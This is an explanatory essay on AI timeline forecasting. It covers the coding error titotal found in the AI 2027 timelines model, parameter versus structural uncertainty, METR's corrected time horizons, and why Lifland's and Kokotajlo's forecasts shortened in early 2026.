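Algorithms account for only half of AI progress in the April model, so overall progress at the halfway point was 2.03 times the 2024 pace under the coded formula, instead of the intended 1.43 times. A run that needs 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, which is close to the model's median, takes 39 months under the intended formula and 31 under the coded one. This simplified calculation gives a difference of about eight months, close to the nine that the forecasters found by rerunning the simulation.

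Varying the parameters would not have revealed the mistake. Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, so each estimate has the value its forecaster chose. As the final multiplier rises from 2.5 to 40, Lifland's 80% interval, the coded formula shortens the wait for the same work from 45 months to 21. A stronger boost from AI should bring the date forward, so this result would not have looked wrong.

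titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards in time. As *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* acknowledges, the multiplier then falls below 1, which would mean that AI assistance had been slowing research down. With 60 months of progress to cover, this happens less than three months before the simulation starts. The forecasters wrote that they would have noticed and fixed the error if they had run this test themselves before publishing.

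Applying the error correction after the May revisions moves the time-horizon median from February to November 2029. This shift is also nine months, so the correction seems to interact little with the others. Together, all the fixes delay the original median by 27 months and reduce the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

### Parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty

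Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values in a model's equations, while structural uncertainty is about whether the equations themselves are right. A Monte Carlo simulation includes only the parameter uncertainty the forecaster puts into it. The April model had wide intervals for doubling times and required horizons, but every run assumed that software research would never get harder, so none of its percentiles accounted for the possibility that it would.

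The boundary between the two can move. Once a modeller replaces a fixed assumption with an adjustable number, as Lifland did in May with the 10% rate of acceleration, anyone can vary it. An analyst can also run two complete sets of equations and give each a weight, but this covers only structures somebody has thought of.

The AI Futures Model also had a structural fault. It converted the time-horizon trend into effective compute as if only humans were doing the research. In August 2026, AI Futures Project explained that AI was by then speeding up research enough to make this approximation misleading, and that the approximation made the model's predicted dates too early.

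Suppose that effective compute grows by 1.2 units a year, that it would grow by 1 unit a year without AI's help, and that the time horizon doubles every four months. (These numbers are invented, and a unit is a fixed multiple of effective compute.) Each doubling then takes 0.4 units, but the model calculates 0.33 because it uses the growth rate without AI's help. When it then simulates growth at the true rate of 1.2 units a year, each doubling takes only 3.3 months. The model therefore predicts faster progress than the trend it was fitted to, even before any further acceleration.

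Errors in the data are easier to deal with. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake in how METR fitted the curves that relate an AI's chance of success to task length. A penalty in the calculation made the curves slightly too shallow. On a shallower curve, success drops to 80% at a shorter task length, so the published 80% time horizons were generally too low for all models. A forecaster whose model starts from one of these horizons can enter the corrected figure and rerun the forecast without changing any equations.

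Another way to look for structural problems is to build a different model. METR built an eight-parameter alternative and found the AI Futures Model's conclusions fairly robust to simplification, so they don't seem to depend on the model's complicated details, although both models could still contain the same mistake.

### The case for using such models anyway

titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on models without strong conceptual justification or empirical validation. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model is better. They pointed out that armed forces plan with war games even though nobody can predict a war precisely.

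Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which has a large upfront cost and pays off over a whole career. Ignoring AI because it is too speculative means assuming that it is far away, while avoiding every costly commitment because the future is uncertain means assuming that it may be close. Both choices rely on an assumption about timelines, and giving an explicit probability at least lets other people see and dispute that assumption.

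The forecasters say that a model helps them combine many considerations and see which arguments matter most. Their best guess is that quantitative extrapolation of trends has a better record than intuition alone. Still, they don't think anyone should trust a model completely, and they advise making plans that would work under a wide range of timelines.

The coding error supports part of their case. They had published their code and offered payment for criticism, and they paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each. A published model can be checked by running it backwards, which nobody could have done with an intuition. But the error also supports titotal's warning, because the published intervals did not account for it and readers had no way to know that the median was nine months too early.

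Lifland used his judgement to allow for possible flaws in his model. In April 2025 his preferred model, the gap method, had a median of December 2028, but his own median was 2030, partly because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete. Corrections in May moved the model's median to March 2030, close to his existing forecast. In December he again set his forecast later than the model's, though he considered the new model better tested and less likely to contain simple bugs.

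The major corrections described here all moved the date later, which lends some support to Lifland's judgement. However, they come from one small group of related models, and they are little help in predicting whether new evidence about AI itself will move the date earlier or later.

### Why the forecasts shortened in early 2026

New evidence soon pointed the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The December post had given Lifland's median as mid-2032, so his shift was between a year and a half and two years.) The project lists four main reasons:

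- METR had released version 1.1 of its time-horizon measurements
- the data now included Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6
- the estimated doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland
- Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him

These four effects overlap. The doubling time is shorter largely because of the new measurements and the new models, so counting all three would count the same evidence twice. Kokotajlo's forecast moved mainly because two numbers changed.

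The project doesn't report how many months each one contributed, but a simplified calculation gives a rough idea. It starts from an illustrative 80% time horizon of half an hour at the end of 2025 and uses the forecasters' median assumption for the new model in December, that each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before. Kokotajlo's old numbers then give a wait of 46.5 months, to November 2029, and his new ones give 31.6 months, to August 2028.

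| | Doubling time changed first | Requirement changed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, 5.5 to 4 months | −12.7 | −11.8 | −12.3 |
| Required horizon, 3 years to 1 year | −2.3 | −3.1 | −2.7 |
| Total | −15.0 | −15.0 | −15.0 |

(The effects come from unrounded figures.)

The shorter doubling time accounts for about four-fifths of the shift, whichever change is applied first. Both calculated dates are close to Kokotajlo's published medians, but this is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out AI-assisted research and changes in the growth of computing power.

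Opus 4.6 influenced both numbers, but this isn't necessarily double counting. Its measured time horizon is evidence about how fast horizons are growing, and its usefulness at that horizon is evidence about how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs.

The forecasters also mention evidence from outside the model. Anthropic's coding tool was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Events had been moving about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and at that pace the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. Some AI company researchers whom the forecasters respect were also still predicting even earlier dates, though the forecasters gave this little weight.

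The same kind of analysis can break down a disagreement between two people. After the April update, a reader asked why Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were still two years apart. Replying on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland put their doubling times first among the differences in explicit parameters, with his at 4.5 months and Kokotajlo's at 4. In the simplified calculation, an extra half-month per doubling adds only four months to Kokotajlo's wait. Outside the model, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference was intuitive. Kokotajlo felt that recent progress in coding agents would lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.
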